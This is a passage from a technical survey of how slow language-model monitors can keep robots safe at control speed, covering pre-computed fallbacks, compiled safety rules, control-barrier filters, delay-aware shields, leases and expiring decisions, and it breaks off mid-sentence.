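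After raising an alarm, AESOP doesn't check for new anomalies until the monitor's verdict arrives. Suppose a second hazard appears just after the first. If the verdict is to continue, the detector restarts and raises another alarm, which triggers a second review. The verdict on the second hazard can then come almost 2K after it appeared, or 8.6 seconds for the real drone. If the first verdict is to divert, the published algorithm commits the drone to the chosen region and never checks for anomalies again.

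The detector takes little enough compute to keep running during the wait. If each new alarm restarted the review, the review might never finish. The controller could instead run a second query alongside the first, if it has a rule for combining the answers.

### Preparing before the alarm

AESOP starts its slow reasoning when the alarm sounds. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which does most of this reasoning beforehand. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that match a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The system works out their positions and stores them as possible goals. Separately, a reasoning model lists types of failure that might occur in these surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".

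FORTRESS then turns the list into a test that it can run quickly. Like AESOP's detector, it represents descriptions as vectors. For each type of failure φ, it measures how far the descriptions of known safe scenes lie from φ, and sets a threshold Δ_φ that nearly all of them exceed. If d(x, φ) is the distance between φ and a description of the objects near a point x, the hazard score is

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - d(x,\phi).$$

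A positive score means the point resembles the failure more closely than safe scenes normally do. In a room under construction, a four-legged robot treated a person and a ladder as safe separately, but matched a person standing on a ladder to "Worker Injury". After an alarm, a planner picks one of the stored goals and looks for a path to it along which no point scores above zero. If it finds none, it tries another goal.

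The slow steps come before the alarm, as the timings from a real drone show.

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing sites | before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List types of failure | before the alarm | 3.7–15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set the thresholds | before the alarm | 3.9–5.4 s, depending on the model |
| Compute hazard scores | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
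| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

Preparing in advance did not make the judgements less accurate overall. Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe scenes passed. On written scenes for boats, FORTRESS scored 0.97, while the best score from models that judged each scene on the spot was 0.83. The corresponding scores were 0.90 and 0.86 on scenes for road vehicles, and 0.90 and 0.87 on data from the four-legged robot.

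The comparison makes FORTRESS look somewhat better than it is, because each of its three scores comes from a different model for producing the vectors. The model that did best on boats scored only 0.73 on the robot's data. On that data, the best version of FORTRESS missed 18% of the hazards, while OpenAI's o4-mini, judging on the spot, missed none but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe scenes. If a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, o4-mini is preferable, as long as there is time to wait for its answer.

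In a simulated city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a rooftop in more than 90% of attempts. An adapted version of AESOP had access to the same landing sites but did not check for hazards of this kind on the way, and it flew too close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. A third system kept four metres away from every object, including harmless ones, and often found no path.

FORTRESS addresses one of AESOP's weaknesses by treating a stored goal as only a candidate. The planner checks it against the objects the drone can detect now, so it rejects a roof that was empty a minute ago but is now crowded. The system can also change its goal on the way. In one simulation, the drone was heading for a landing spot on the ground when a skydiver and a falling box came down towards it, and it switched to a building.

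Ganai and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a path with enough clearance to allow for steering errors, the robot will follow it safely to the goal. Unlike AESOP's theorem, their proof doesn't guarantee that a path will exist when the alarm sounds. It also doesn't cover the 1.3 seconds that planning takes, during which a drone moving at 2.5 metres a second travels about 3.2 metres. The two methods would complement each other, because AESOP's shared stretch would only have to cover those 1.3 seconds instead of the much longer wait for a reasoning model.

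FORTRESS still depends on a separate detector to raise the alarm and on people to describe the general kinds of fallback. It can recognise only hazards that resemble something on its list of failure types, though accuracy generally improved as the list grew from one type to fifty. It also keeps the same distance from a hazard however fast the hazard is moving, which its developers acknowledge as a limitation.

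### Setting a deadline by the robot's clock

AESOP and FORTRESS both leave open what to do if an answer takes far longer than expected. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, removes the need for a limit on the answer time. When the language model starts to think, the robot calculates

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \text{the latest time at which it can start braking and still stay clear of walls and people.}$$

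The robot follows its current plan until T_safe, then brakes whether or not the monitor has answered. This is the Simplex condition in a different form. The robot calculates in advance when braking will stop being possible, instead of repeatedly checking whether it still is.

Since the robot can't know where people will walk, it surrounds each predicted path with a disc that grows over time, and adds a margin for its own steering errors. Iqbal sized both from simulated data so that real movements stay inside them with at least a chosen probability. That probability holds only if new situations resemble the data, so a walker who behaves quite differently from the simulated ones could invalidate the deadline.

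When the monitor's answer arrives, the robot turns it into a new route, predicts where it will be after a short fixed delay, and checks the route from that position with the same margins. The answer takes effect only if the route passes this check in time. Otherwise, the old deadline still applies.

Iqbal tested the method in 81,000 simulated missions. A robot had to cross a building with four pedestrians who never gave way, while a model with 4 billion parameters interpreted a delivery request or a sign about closed corridors. Letting the model reason before it answered reduced the share of wrong decisions about signs from 25% to 1%. The robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving. Late arrivals fell by up to 64% when the robot kept going until the deadline instead of stopping as soon as the model began to think.

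But in 23% of the missions in the main round of tests, pedestrians walked into the robot after it had stopped. The figure was 32% in 600 further missions where the model ran live on a robot's onboard computer. The onboard computer rejected two to seven times as many new routes as the offline tests did, so the robot stopped more often. It also stood still for longer, because the deadline was never more than ten seconds away and the model took 26 to 93 seconds on average to finish reasoning.

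Real people would usually walk around a stationary robot, so these rates are probably much too high for an ordinary corridor. They still show that the results depend heavily on how safety is defined. Iqbal's clearance check ignores any moment when the robot is fully at rest, on the principle that a stationary robot is not at fault. That may be reasonable for a small indoor robot, but a car that stops on a railway crossing has not reached a recovery region. For such a robot, the calculation would need to find the last moment it can reach a suitable place, rather than the last moment it can brake.

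Frequent stopping is also a problem in itself. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for a robot that has no acceptable action left. The robot brakes first, then tries to back up to its last good position, then plans again with a wider search, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides, because a robot that hardly moves would look very safe from its collision rate alone.

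### Doing what can be undone

Some robots can keep working while they wait, because many of their actions are reversible. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei et al., 2026) applies this to a robot that maintains equipment on the Moon. In one example, a power unit has failed and the only working spare part is inside another unit that is switched on. Removing the spare will permanently damage a connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes. Meanwhile, it removes the failed part from the broken unit, a step it can reverse if the answer is no.

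One approach lets the robot take reversible actions on the planner's unverified assumptions but requires it to verify every condition for an irreversible one. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, the robot never took an irreversible action under false conditions. A system that acted on all its assumptions did so in 7% of trials. The checks added little time because the robot could skip them for reversible actions. Its median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a system that verified the conditions for every action.

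The rule needs no equivalent of K because it does not depend on when the slow model answers. It does need accurate sensors and a correct list of irreversible actions. It suits a robot standing beside a power unit much better than a drone in flight, which drains its battery and may lose its landing sites while it waits.

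## How can slow judgement be turned into checks that run at the policy's speed?

A robot doesn't have to wait for its monitor if the monitor has already turned its judgement into a test that takes a few milliseconds. FORTRESS does this for the route a drone takes after an alarm, and the same approach can cover every action in normal operation. A large model can write rules for ordinary code to enforce, a filter can correct each command before it reaches the motors, or developers can train the judgement into a small model or into the policy itself. The slow reasoning always happens before the action, so its result must stay true for as long as the robot relies on it.

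### Rules that a model writes and code enforces

Suppose that a robot has to carry a pan of food to a stove without spilling it. One way to monitor this is to keep sending pictures to a vision-language model and asking whether the pan is level. Each answer takes time, and a single picture may not reveal a small tilt. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, instead ask the model once, at the start of each sub-task, to write a program that measures the tilt:

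1. GPT-4o looks at the scene, chooses the next sub-task and lists the conditions that must hold during it, one of which is that the pan should stay horizontal.
2. A second model marks out the pan's surface in the images, and the system reduces that surface to a few points in three-dimensional space.
3. GPT-4o receives the images with the points marked and writes a short program. The program calculates the angle between the vertical and a line perpendicular to the pan, and reports a failure if the angle exceeds a tolerance, such as 15 degrees.
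4. While the robot moves, a tracking model follows the points and the program runs continuously. If it reports a failure, the robot stops at once and GPT-4o plans again, using the program's description of what went wrong.

The rule doesn't go stale when the pan moves, because it describes the pan rather than a place in the room. GPT-4o determines that tilting matters and how much tilt is acceptable, while the tracker supplies the pan's current position.

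Zhou and colleagues compared Code-as-Monitor with DoReMi, which asks a vision-language model at short intervals whether the conditions still hold. In a simulated tea-pouring task, with ten attempts per setting, the robot's policy succeeded in 10% to 20% of attempts without a monitor and in 30% to 50% with Code-as-Monitor. It never succeeded with DoReMi, whose model misjudged the teapot's tilt from single images, which shows that an inaccurate monitor can be worse than none. On two other tasks in the same simulator, Code-as-Monitor finished about 35% sooner than DoReMi on average and used about half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

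The system tests every branch of a new program before the robot starts, and requests a new version if any branch produces an error. This catches programs that crash, but not programs that run without errors but use the wrong tolerance.

Laboratories already have written safety rules, so the task there is to translate them into checks. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) follows one such rule through this process. The rule for hydrochloric acid is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Mixing the acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, gives off chlorine gas. An 8-billion-parameter language model that Yang and colleagues trained for this purpose turns the sentence into a form with fixed fields.

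| Field | Value for this rule |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block the action |

A compiler then picks the matching check from a library and fills in the two substances. At every control step, the software selects the rules that apply to the policy's proposed action and evaluates them against a record of each container's contents, fill level and temperature. It does this without running a language model. If the robot is about to pour hydrochloric acid into a flask of bleach, the check finds sodium hypochlorite in the flask and blocks the action.

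Yang and colleagues tested LabGuard only in simulation. Across ordinary laboratory tasks, its intervention rate never exceeded 0.5%, and it didn't lower the policy's success rate. In a pouring test where a weak policy was likely to act unsafely, LabGuard cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, with an intervention rate of 3.2%. But one component, a filter that enforces ordinary limits on the arm's speed, joints and workspace, cut violations to 0.9 by itself, so much of the improvement in that test didn't depend on translating chemical rules.

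In another of their results, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors from an untrained version of the language model to 23.8% with monitors from the trained version. Both figures are for monitored robots, so the difference measures the benefit of better translation rather than of monitoring itself.

In a further test on 100 recorded scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones. It caught 54 when it used translations that people had checked, so translation mistakes account for 13 of the misses. The other 16 involved hazards for which the library had no check, such as reactions that release heat. The compiler also rejects any rule that it can't turn into a valid check. That is better than running a faulty check, but unless someone notices the rejection, the robot works without the rule.

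Dong and colleagues describe a test of Safety Chip, a system that writes rules as logical formulas and enforces them separately from the model that plans the robot's actions. On a four-legged Spot robot, with formulas that experts had checked, the system stayed safe as the number of rules grew. The same planner did not stay safe when it had the rules only in its prompt.

### Filters that correct each action

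When Code-as-Monitor finds a violation, it stops the robot, which is drastic when the error is small. A *safety filter* instead changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it.

Take a robot that is driving towards a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its strongest braking, a suitable function is

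$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The second term is the distance the robot needs to stop, so h is the distance it has to spare. The filter lets h shrink, but only slowly when little is left. Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, write the condition as

$$h + \dot h \ge 0,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. If time is in seconds, the robot may use up its spare distance at no more than h metres a second. For an acceleration a, the rate of change is ḣ = −v − va/b, so the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration:

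$$a \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table gives the limit for a robot moving at 2 metres a second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared.

| Distance to wall | Distance to spare | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest allowed command. The filter takes control gradually, unlike the decision module of a Simplex system, which switches to a fallback all at once.

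The slow model's judgement enters the filter through d. In the hot pan example, the filter can measure d from the edge of the keep-out zone that follows the child. CORE, from Dong and colleagues' survey, uses this type of filter.

The condition above guarantees safety only if the filter corrects the robot continuously. A real filter checks at intervals, and a long interval can be dangerous. At five metres from the wall, the robot is allowed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If it does so for one second before the next check, it will be two metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and will need four metres to stop. The filter therefore has to test where the command will leave the robot at the next check.

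Huang and colleagues solve the same problem for models that generate a whole path by refining random noise in steps. Older methods were designed in theory to correct the path continuously, so in practice they needed many small steps. The new method, ASAP, directly limits the result of the next step, so its guarantee holds even when the model generates the path in one step. On a real robot that handed over objects near an obstacle, ASAP took 0.04 seconds per plan, more than 200 times faster than the safe method they compared it with.

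Some safety requirements have no convenient formula. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate something like h from camera images and a constraint in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle". For each command the policy proposes, the network estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the constraint if it carried out that command and then acted as safely as it could. If that is too close, the filter replaces the command.

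The simulated robot needs 20 commands a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each check. Interpreting the images and the words takes about 42 milliseconds, and judging the command takes less than half a millisecond more. In *direct mode*, the filter replaces an unsafe command with the output of a second network trained to be as safe as possible, and the whole process takes about 43 milliseconds. In *sampling mode*, the filter scores 100 or more alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the policy's original command. This takes about 220 milliseconds, over four times the limit. The simulator paused during these calculations, so the sampling results don't include the effect of the delay.

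| | No filter | Sampling mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 44% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 5% |

The faster mode was no less safe than the slower one, though each figure comes from 50 scenes, so small differences mean little. Sampling had a clearer advantage in stacking three blocks, succeeding in 52% of runs compared with 33% for direct mode.

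The filter still allowed collisions in many runs, and the wiping robot hardly wiped anything. Poor vision explains only part of this. When Tabbara and colleagues gave a version of the filter every object's exact position, collisions fell from 72% to 48% in the wiping task but stayed at 46% in the block task. A learned estimate of safety lacks a guarantee like the braking formula's, because it may be wrong just when the robot needs it.

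Many policies also produce a batch of actions from one observation, as Li and colleagues explain. If a filter checks only the start of a batch, the robot carries out the rest based on an outdated check, so the filter needs to check every action against a new measurement.

### When the measurements are late

Even a fast filter makes mistakes if its measurements are old. Suppose that the robot near the wall is moving steadily at 2 metres a second and its distance readings are half a second late. A reading of two metres calls for half braking, according to the table above. But the robot has travelled another metre since then, and now only full braking will save it. To allow for a delay of τ seconds at a steady speed, the filter has to use

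$$h = d_{\text{old}} - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The robot must now be braking fully by the time the reading is two metres instead of one. This correction can be exact for a wall, because the robot can record its own movement, but a person might have walked in any direction since the reading. At 1.5 metres a second, that adds as much as 0.75 metres of uncertainty. The filter must also allow for where the person might walk while the robot brakes.

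Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, address this problem more generally with a *shield*, a component that removes or replaces unsafe actions using calculations made in advance. To build one, engineers describe the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states and treat safety as a game in which the surroundings try to cause an accident. An action is safe if the robot can still avoid an accident indefinitely, whatever its surroundings do.

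Without a delay, the shield looks up the current state and finds the safe actions for it. If its information is δ steps old, it knows only the state at that time and the δ actions that the robot has issued since. It therefore has to consider the set

$$F = \{\text{every state the system could have reached since the last reading, given those actions}\}.$$

A new action must be safe in every state in F. It must also leave the robot with a safe choice at the next step, when the shield will again be δ steps behind.

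In one of their tests, a simulated car approaches a crossing, and a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from the last known position, and the shield brakes for the worst possibility. In a second test, two cars approach a junction. As the delay increased, the shield braked earlier, and then often switched off and on again because the other car usually didn't behave as badly as it could have. The cars never collided in the junction scenarios. With pedestrians, the shield occasionally had no permitted action left because the model rounds positions and speeds, but the car never broke the safety rule.

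They measured how much caution reduced performance in a simpler world, a grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps, and the time it took to calculate the shield for the pedestrian test.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
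| Time to calculate the pedestrian shield | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures. The method suits the delays of sensors and networks much better than those of a reasoning model. Adding the last step of delay multiplied the calculation time by 3.5. If each further step did the same, a shield for a delay of ten steps, or five seconds, would take about nine days to calculate. The shield would also have to allow for a pedestrian being anywhere within ten metres of their last known position. A slow model is more useful for deciding which states count as unsafe, before anyone calculates the shield.

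*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops delay-resistant shields for two places in the control loop. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and a post-shield corrects the policy's choice. Both need the same calculation of what is safe under the delay. Tests in the driving simulator again covered pedestrians and cars at junctions.

### Training the judgement in

A shield can also run while the policy is learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, and some errors could damage a real robot. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a shield should block these errors during training. The policy can then practise safely, and it learns ways of doing the task that the shield permits, which should mean fewer interventions later.

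But a policy that the shield always corrects may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Developers can penalise the policy whenever the shield intervenes, and keeping the shield after training is also prudent. Training should include the delay the robot will have in use. Otherwise, the policy will adapt to a shield that intervenes late and seldom, and then have to work with one that keeps it much further from danger.

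Another option is *distillation*, in which developers have a slow model judge many examples and train a small model to give the same answers. The small model then runs beside the policy and checks each action. The quality of the slow model's answers matters more than the small model's speed, since the part of Tabbara and colleagues' filter that judges a command takes less than half a millisecond.

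Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images from robot simulations, half of which showed a failure, such as the arm touching an object it should avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76% of the images correctly but detected only 56% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 86% of the failures but also reported a failure in 64% of the safe images. A small model that copied Gemini perfectly would miss 44% of failures, and one that detected only nine in ten of the failures Gemini does would miss about half. Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained their filter on exact distances from the simulator rather than on a vision-language model's judgements.

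These were quick judgements of single moments, but labels for training don't have to be made quickly. A slow model can take minutes over each example, look at it from several cameras and use what happened afterwards, none of which is possible while the robot is waiting. People can also correct its answers. LabGuard gives some evidence that a small model can do well with good labels. Its 8-billion-parameter translator, trained on examples that five people had reviewed, produced monitors that left 23.8% unsafe events, compared with 32.4% for a general 72-billion-parameter model with no special training. However, the translator works before the robot starts, and judging live actions may be harder.

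A distilled judge has its training data's preferences built in, so changing a rule means retraining it. A policy or filter that takes the current constraint as an input avoids that retraining. But adding the constraint to an ordinary robot policy's instructions isn't enough. Tabbara and colleagues found that this can have little effect on what the policy does, probably because it was trained on few such instructions.

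Their filter learns from many constraints, so it can respond when the wording changes. In one test, the scene held two objects and the constraint named only one. The arm touched the named object in 26% of runs when the controller steered towards it, compared with 74% for the other object. The filter was therefore following the constraint to some extent, not just avoiding everything. In the stacking task, the constraint changed with each block, and the same filter applied the new one.

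The more flexible single filter, which takes the constraint as an input, did worse on some tasks. In the wiping task with exact object positions, it cut collisions only to 48%, while separate filters for each obstacle cut them to 18%. In the stacking tasks, the single filter was usually as good or better at getting the robot to pick up the right block.

A policy could take the constraint's age as an input too, and act more cautiously as it grows. Suppose that a slow monitor reports that the next four metres of a corridor are clear, and that a person could come from beyond that point at 1.5 metres a second. If the robot has moved little since then, a report of age A guarantees only 4 − 1.5A metres. The highest speed from which the robot can stop within that distance is

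$$v = \sqrt{2b\,(4 - 1.5A)}.$$

With the same brakes as before, the limit is 4 metres a second for a new report, 2 metres a second after two seconds, and zero after about 2.7 seconds. If the calculation allows for the person's movement while the robot brakes, the limit falls to about 2.8 metres a second for a new report and 1 metre a second after two seconds.

Where such a formula exists, enforcing it is better than hoping that a policy learns it. Learning would be more useful when nobody knows how quickly a judgement will go out of date, for example how soon a spill will spread across a floor. Developers would have to train the policy with constraints of many ages and penalise the accidents that old ones cause. If old constraints in the training data were nearly always still correct, the policy would learn to ignore their age.

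In Chen and colleagues' experiment with RAVEL, the robot succeeded much less often when its fast module received an age that was too low, so a network can learn to depend on this input. But that module used the age to aim better at moving objects, not to slow down when a safety limit might be out of date.

### What should trigger a new rule?

The main objection to all these methods is that a compiled rule is fast but fixed, so it protects the robot only from hazards foreseen when a person or model wrote it. The 16 scenarios that LabGuard could never have caught are one example. Code-as-Monitor can detect things that move or turn, but not a gripper pulling the wrong way on a drawer that doesn't move, or water running from a half-closed tap. Tabbara and colleagues' filter also became less reliable with objects it hadn't trained on. In the two-object test, the arm hit the named obstacle in 52%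 of runs with these objects, up from 26% with familiar ones.

Rules written for the current scene are less limited than general ones. Dong and colleagues report that CORE, which infers hazards from what the robot sees, prevented far more violations than generic rules written before deployment. But writing rules for each scene requires calling the slow model more often, so the system needs a way to decide when to call it.

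Systems differ widely in how often they update their checks. According to Dong and colleagues, Safety Chip writes its rules once, FORTRESS updates its rules periodically, and RoboSafe does so at every step of a task. Code-as-Monitor writes a new program when a sub-task ends or the current program reports a failure. The robot stands still while GPT-4o runs, which is acceptable for an arm at a table, but a drone would need a fallback. AgentChord reduces these waits by preparing a response to each failure its model can predict, along with code that selects among the responses. It finished real tasks with disturbances sooner than Code-as-Monitor, but a failure outside its list may still require a new plan.

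The system needs a trigger for writing new rules that doesn't depend on the existing ones, such as the detector for unfamiliar scenes on Sinha and colleagues' drone. If a child walks into the kitchen while the robot is carrying the pan level, the tilt check passes at every step, so nothing in the existing rules prompts the model to write one about the child. The detector can miss hazards too, so it is sensible to add regular updates, at intervals that suit how quickly the surroundings change. Poor measurements can also trigger a call to a model. Cybo-Waiter, another system in the survey, normally checks its conditions geometrically and consults a vision-language model only when the geometric evidence is uncertain.

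Switching to the new rule can also cause problems. Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres a second when a new rule requires it to stay a metre away because the wall is hot. It needs a metre to stop, so it will stop 40 centimetres from the wall whatever the filter does. The braking guarantee applies only if the robot is within the limits when the rule takes effect. The filter should therefore calculate h under the new rule before switching. If h is negative, the robot can't comply in time, and the system should start its fallback at once while continuing to enforce the old rule.

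## Can a slow decision state the conditions under which it expires?

The rules and filters described so far stay in force until something replaces them. When a slow monitor makes a decision, it could instead specify what will end it. This could be a time limit, a test of the state of the world that a machine runs repeatedly, or a message withdrawing the decision. Computer and control engineers have used all three for decades, and their experience shows the drawbacks of each.

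### Time limits

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes time limits for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A *lease* is a fixed term during which nobody can change a file without the leaseholder's approval. In the paper's example, a workstation opens a program and receives a ten-second lease on it. If it opens the program again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without checking with the server. After ten seconds, it has to check again. If someone tries to install a new version, the server delays the change until every leaseholder has approved it or its lease has expired. A crashed workstation can therefore delay the change only until its lease ends.

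Short terms cost messages. If a computer reads a file R times a second and can use each lease for t seconds, one request covers 1 + Rt reads on average. For a file that only one computer uses, the checking traffic is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+Rt}$$

of what it would be if the computer asked the server at every read. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, R was 0.864, so a ten-second term cut this traffic to about 10%. That left the server's total traffic only 4.5% above the level that endless leases would give. Longer terms had little left to save, and they make changes wait longer when a leaseholder is unreachable.

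The usable term is shorter than the one the server grants, because the lease takes time to arrive and clocks disagree:

$$\text{usable term} = \max(0,\ \text{granted term} - \text{delivery time} - \text{clock allowance}).$$

A slow monitor's reasoning time counts toward its delivery time and can use up a decision's whole term. If a relevant change occurs every ten seconds on average, an observation has a 5% chance of being out of date after half a second. An operator who accepts no more risk than that can't use a monitor with a two-second latency, because every decision would expire before it arrived.

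A server can guarantee a lease because every change to the file passes through it, whereas a monitor that declares a corridor clear for four seconds can't control who walks into it. Gray and Cheriton distinguish leases from *hints*, such as the internet addresses that computers store for a set time even though the owner may change them sooner. Most judgements about the physical world are hints in this sense, so a time limit restricts how long an error can last but doesn't prevent it.

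Leases can also run out together. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses leases between its physical servers and the software that manages them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 in which a database fault stopped renewals for more than two and a half hours. When the database recovered, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart the management software. The last servers regained their leases three hours after the database recovered.

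### Tests on the state of the world

A time limit ends sound and unsound decisions alike. The alternative is to end a decision when the facts have moved too far from those that justified it. Control engineers use the same idea in *event-triggered control*, where a sensor compares the present state x(t) with the state it last reported, x(t_k), and sends an update only when

$$|x(t) - x(t_k)| > \delta.$$

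*Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 2002) showed that for some simple systems this gives better control than measuring at fixed intervals. The threshold δ sets the balance between traffic and accuracy. *Adaptive Event-triggered Control with Sampled Transmitted Output and Controller Dynamics* (2024) reports a simulation in which a smaller threshold produced more messages but kept the error within tighter bounds.

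Suppose a robot's monitor updates a keep-out zone whenever a person has moved half a metre. Someone sitting at a desk triggers no updates, while someone walking at 1.5 metres a second triggers one every third of a second. But the threshold doesn't make the monitor faster, so each new zone still takes effect late.

*ASSCG* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated car, driven by a fast planner that uses stored guidance from a 13-billion-parameter language model. When the system refreshed the guidance every half second, it scored 64.27 on a 100-point scale that combines safety, progress and comfort. When a small network chose at each moment whether to refresh, reuse or ignore the guidance, the system scored 67.28, with the same average computing time and nearly the same number of refreshes. Choosing among the three at random, in the same proportions, scored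 only 62.79, so the gain came from the timing.

The best fixed interval also varied too widely with the scene for any single time limit to suit. It was a tenth of a second behind a long vehicle and five seconds when pulling away at traffic lights, and in hard cornering the car did best with no guidance. The disadvantage of a learned test like this one is that people can't tell from it when it will discard a decision. A *validity condition* is a simpler test, written so that people can inspect it, that needs little enough computation to run continuously.

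The timing of the test also matters. The AWS outage began with a check that ran only once. Several programs update the database's address records, following plans that another program writes. Before applying a plan, each program checked that the plan was newer than the one in force. One program passed this check, then met unusual delays and kept retrying. Meanwhile, another program installed a much newer plan. The delayed program's check was stale by then, AWS notes, and the program overwrote the newer plan with its old one. An automatic clean-up then deleted the old plan along with every address for the database. A second check at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan, provided no other program could act between the check and the write.

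### Withdrawal

Some changes, such as a new rule or an operator's change of mind, don't show up in any measurement. Whoever knows about the change then has to withdraw the decision, and the message has to arrive. In the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, the server notified computers when a file changed, and their copies otherwise remained valid indefinitely. If the server couldn't reach a computer, it let the change go ahead, and that computer might use an outdated copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

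Event-triggered systems have the same problem. Because they send fewer messages, a lost or late one may do more harm, as the 2017 survey *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* points out. If silence means "no change", the receiver can't distinguish a broken connection from a period in which nothing changed.

Gray and Cheriton also describe the opposite arrangement, for files that many computers use but people rarely change. The server regularly broadcasts a renewal of all the leases and withdraws a lease by leaving it out of the broadcast. A lease therefore also ends if the connection breaks. This suits permissions better, because the policy loses them when the monitor fails, but the monitor must keep renewing permissions that haven't changed.

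A slow monitor's decision to withdraw approval can itself be out of date. In *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026), simulated robots reuse familiar sequences of plans while a language model reviews them in the background. If the model recommends a plan that the robot has not followed since the query was sent, that plan replaces the current one, even though the situation may have changed since then. If the model approves the current plan, the system doesn't query it again until that plan ends, so the model can't withdraw its approval before then.

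### A decision with its own expiry terms

*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) combines a time limit with tests on the state of the world. The system drives a simulated car on a three-lane highway among 20 other vehicles. Software first predicts what might follow from each action the car could take, such as changing lane or slowing down. Some futures assume normal traffic, while others include a vehicle cutting in or a hazard such as a blocked lane. A language model selects one future, and the system stores the choice as a *forecast* with several fields. In the example below, the two thresholds are Qiu and Schotten's.

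| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | keep the lane and speed |
| Horizon | 4 seconds |
| Validity condition (must stay true) | gap to the vehicle in front is at least 12 m |
| Abort condition (must stay false) | time to collision is below 2 s |
| Fallback | slow down |
| Authority | medium |

The time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The conditions can also refer to a *drift score* d, between 0 and 1. It rises when the gap or the time to collision falls below what the forecast expected, or when the car is in a different lane. A forecast becomes invalid when any one of four things happens:

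$$
\text{invalid} =
\begin{cases}
t > t_{\text{issue}} + h & \text{(the horizon has passed), or}\\
d > \tau & \text{(drift exceeds its limit), or}\\
\text{a validity condition is false, or}\\
\text{an abort condition is true.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here t is the current time, h is the horizon, and the drift limit τ depends on the forecast's authority. When a forecast becomes invalid, the car takes a fallback action within one step and the system requests a new forecast.

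As an example of the rule, suppose the car is following another at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind. The forecast in the table has just taken effect when the leading car starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Ignoring drift, the measurements then change as follows.

| Time since braking began | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 28 m | 4 m/s | 7.0 s |
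| 2 s | 22 m | 8 m/s | 2.8 s |
| 2.4 s | 18.5 m | 9.6 m/s | 1.9 s |
| 3 s | 12 m | 12 m/s | 1.0 s |

If the system checks the conditions ten times a second, the abort condition ends the forecast after 2.4 seconds, well before the horizon. If the car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it avoids the leading car by about 7 metres. If the system checks only once a second, as in Qiu and Schotten's simulation, the abort condition takes effect only after 3 seconds. With the same braking, the car hits the leading car at a closing speed of about 7 metres per second. The threshold therefore needs the same allowance for late switching as a Simplex system.

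### What the horizon sweep measured

Qiu and Schotten varied the horizon from 1 to 12 seconds, using GPT-5.4 mini. At each setting they ran the simulation from the same ten random seeds, for 20 steps of one second. They report an *effective lag*, which they define as

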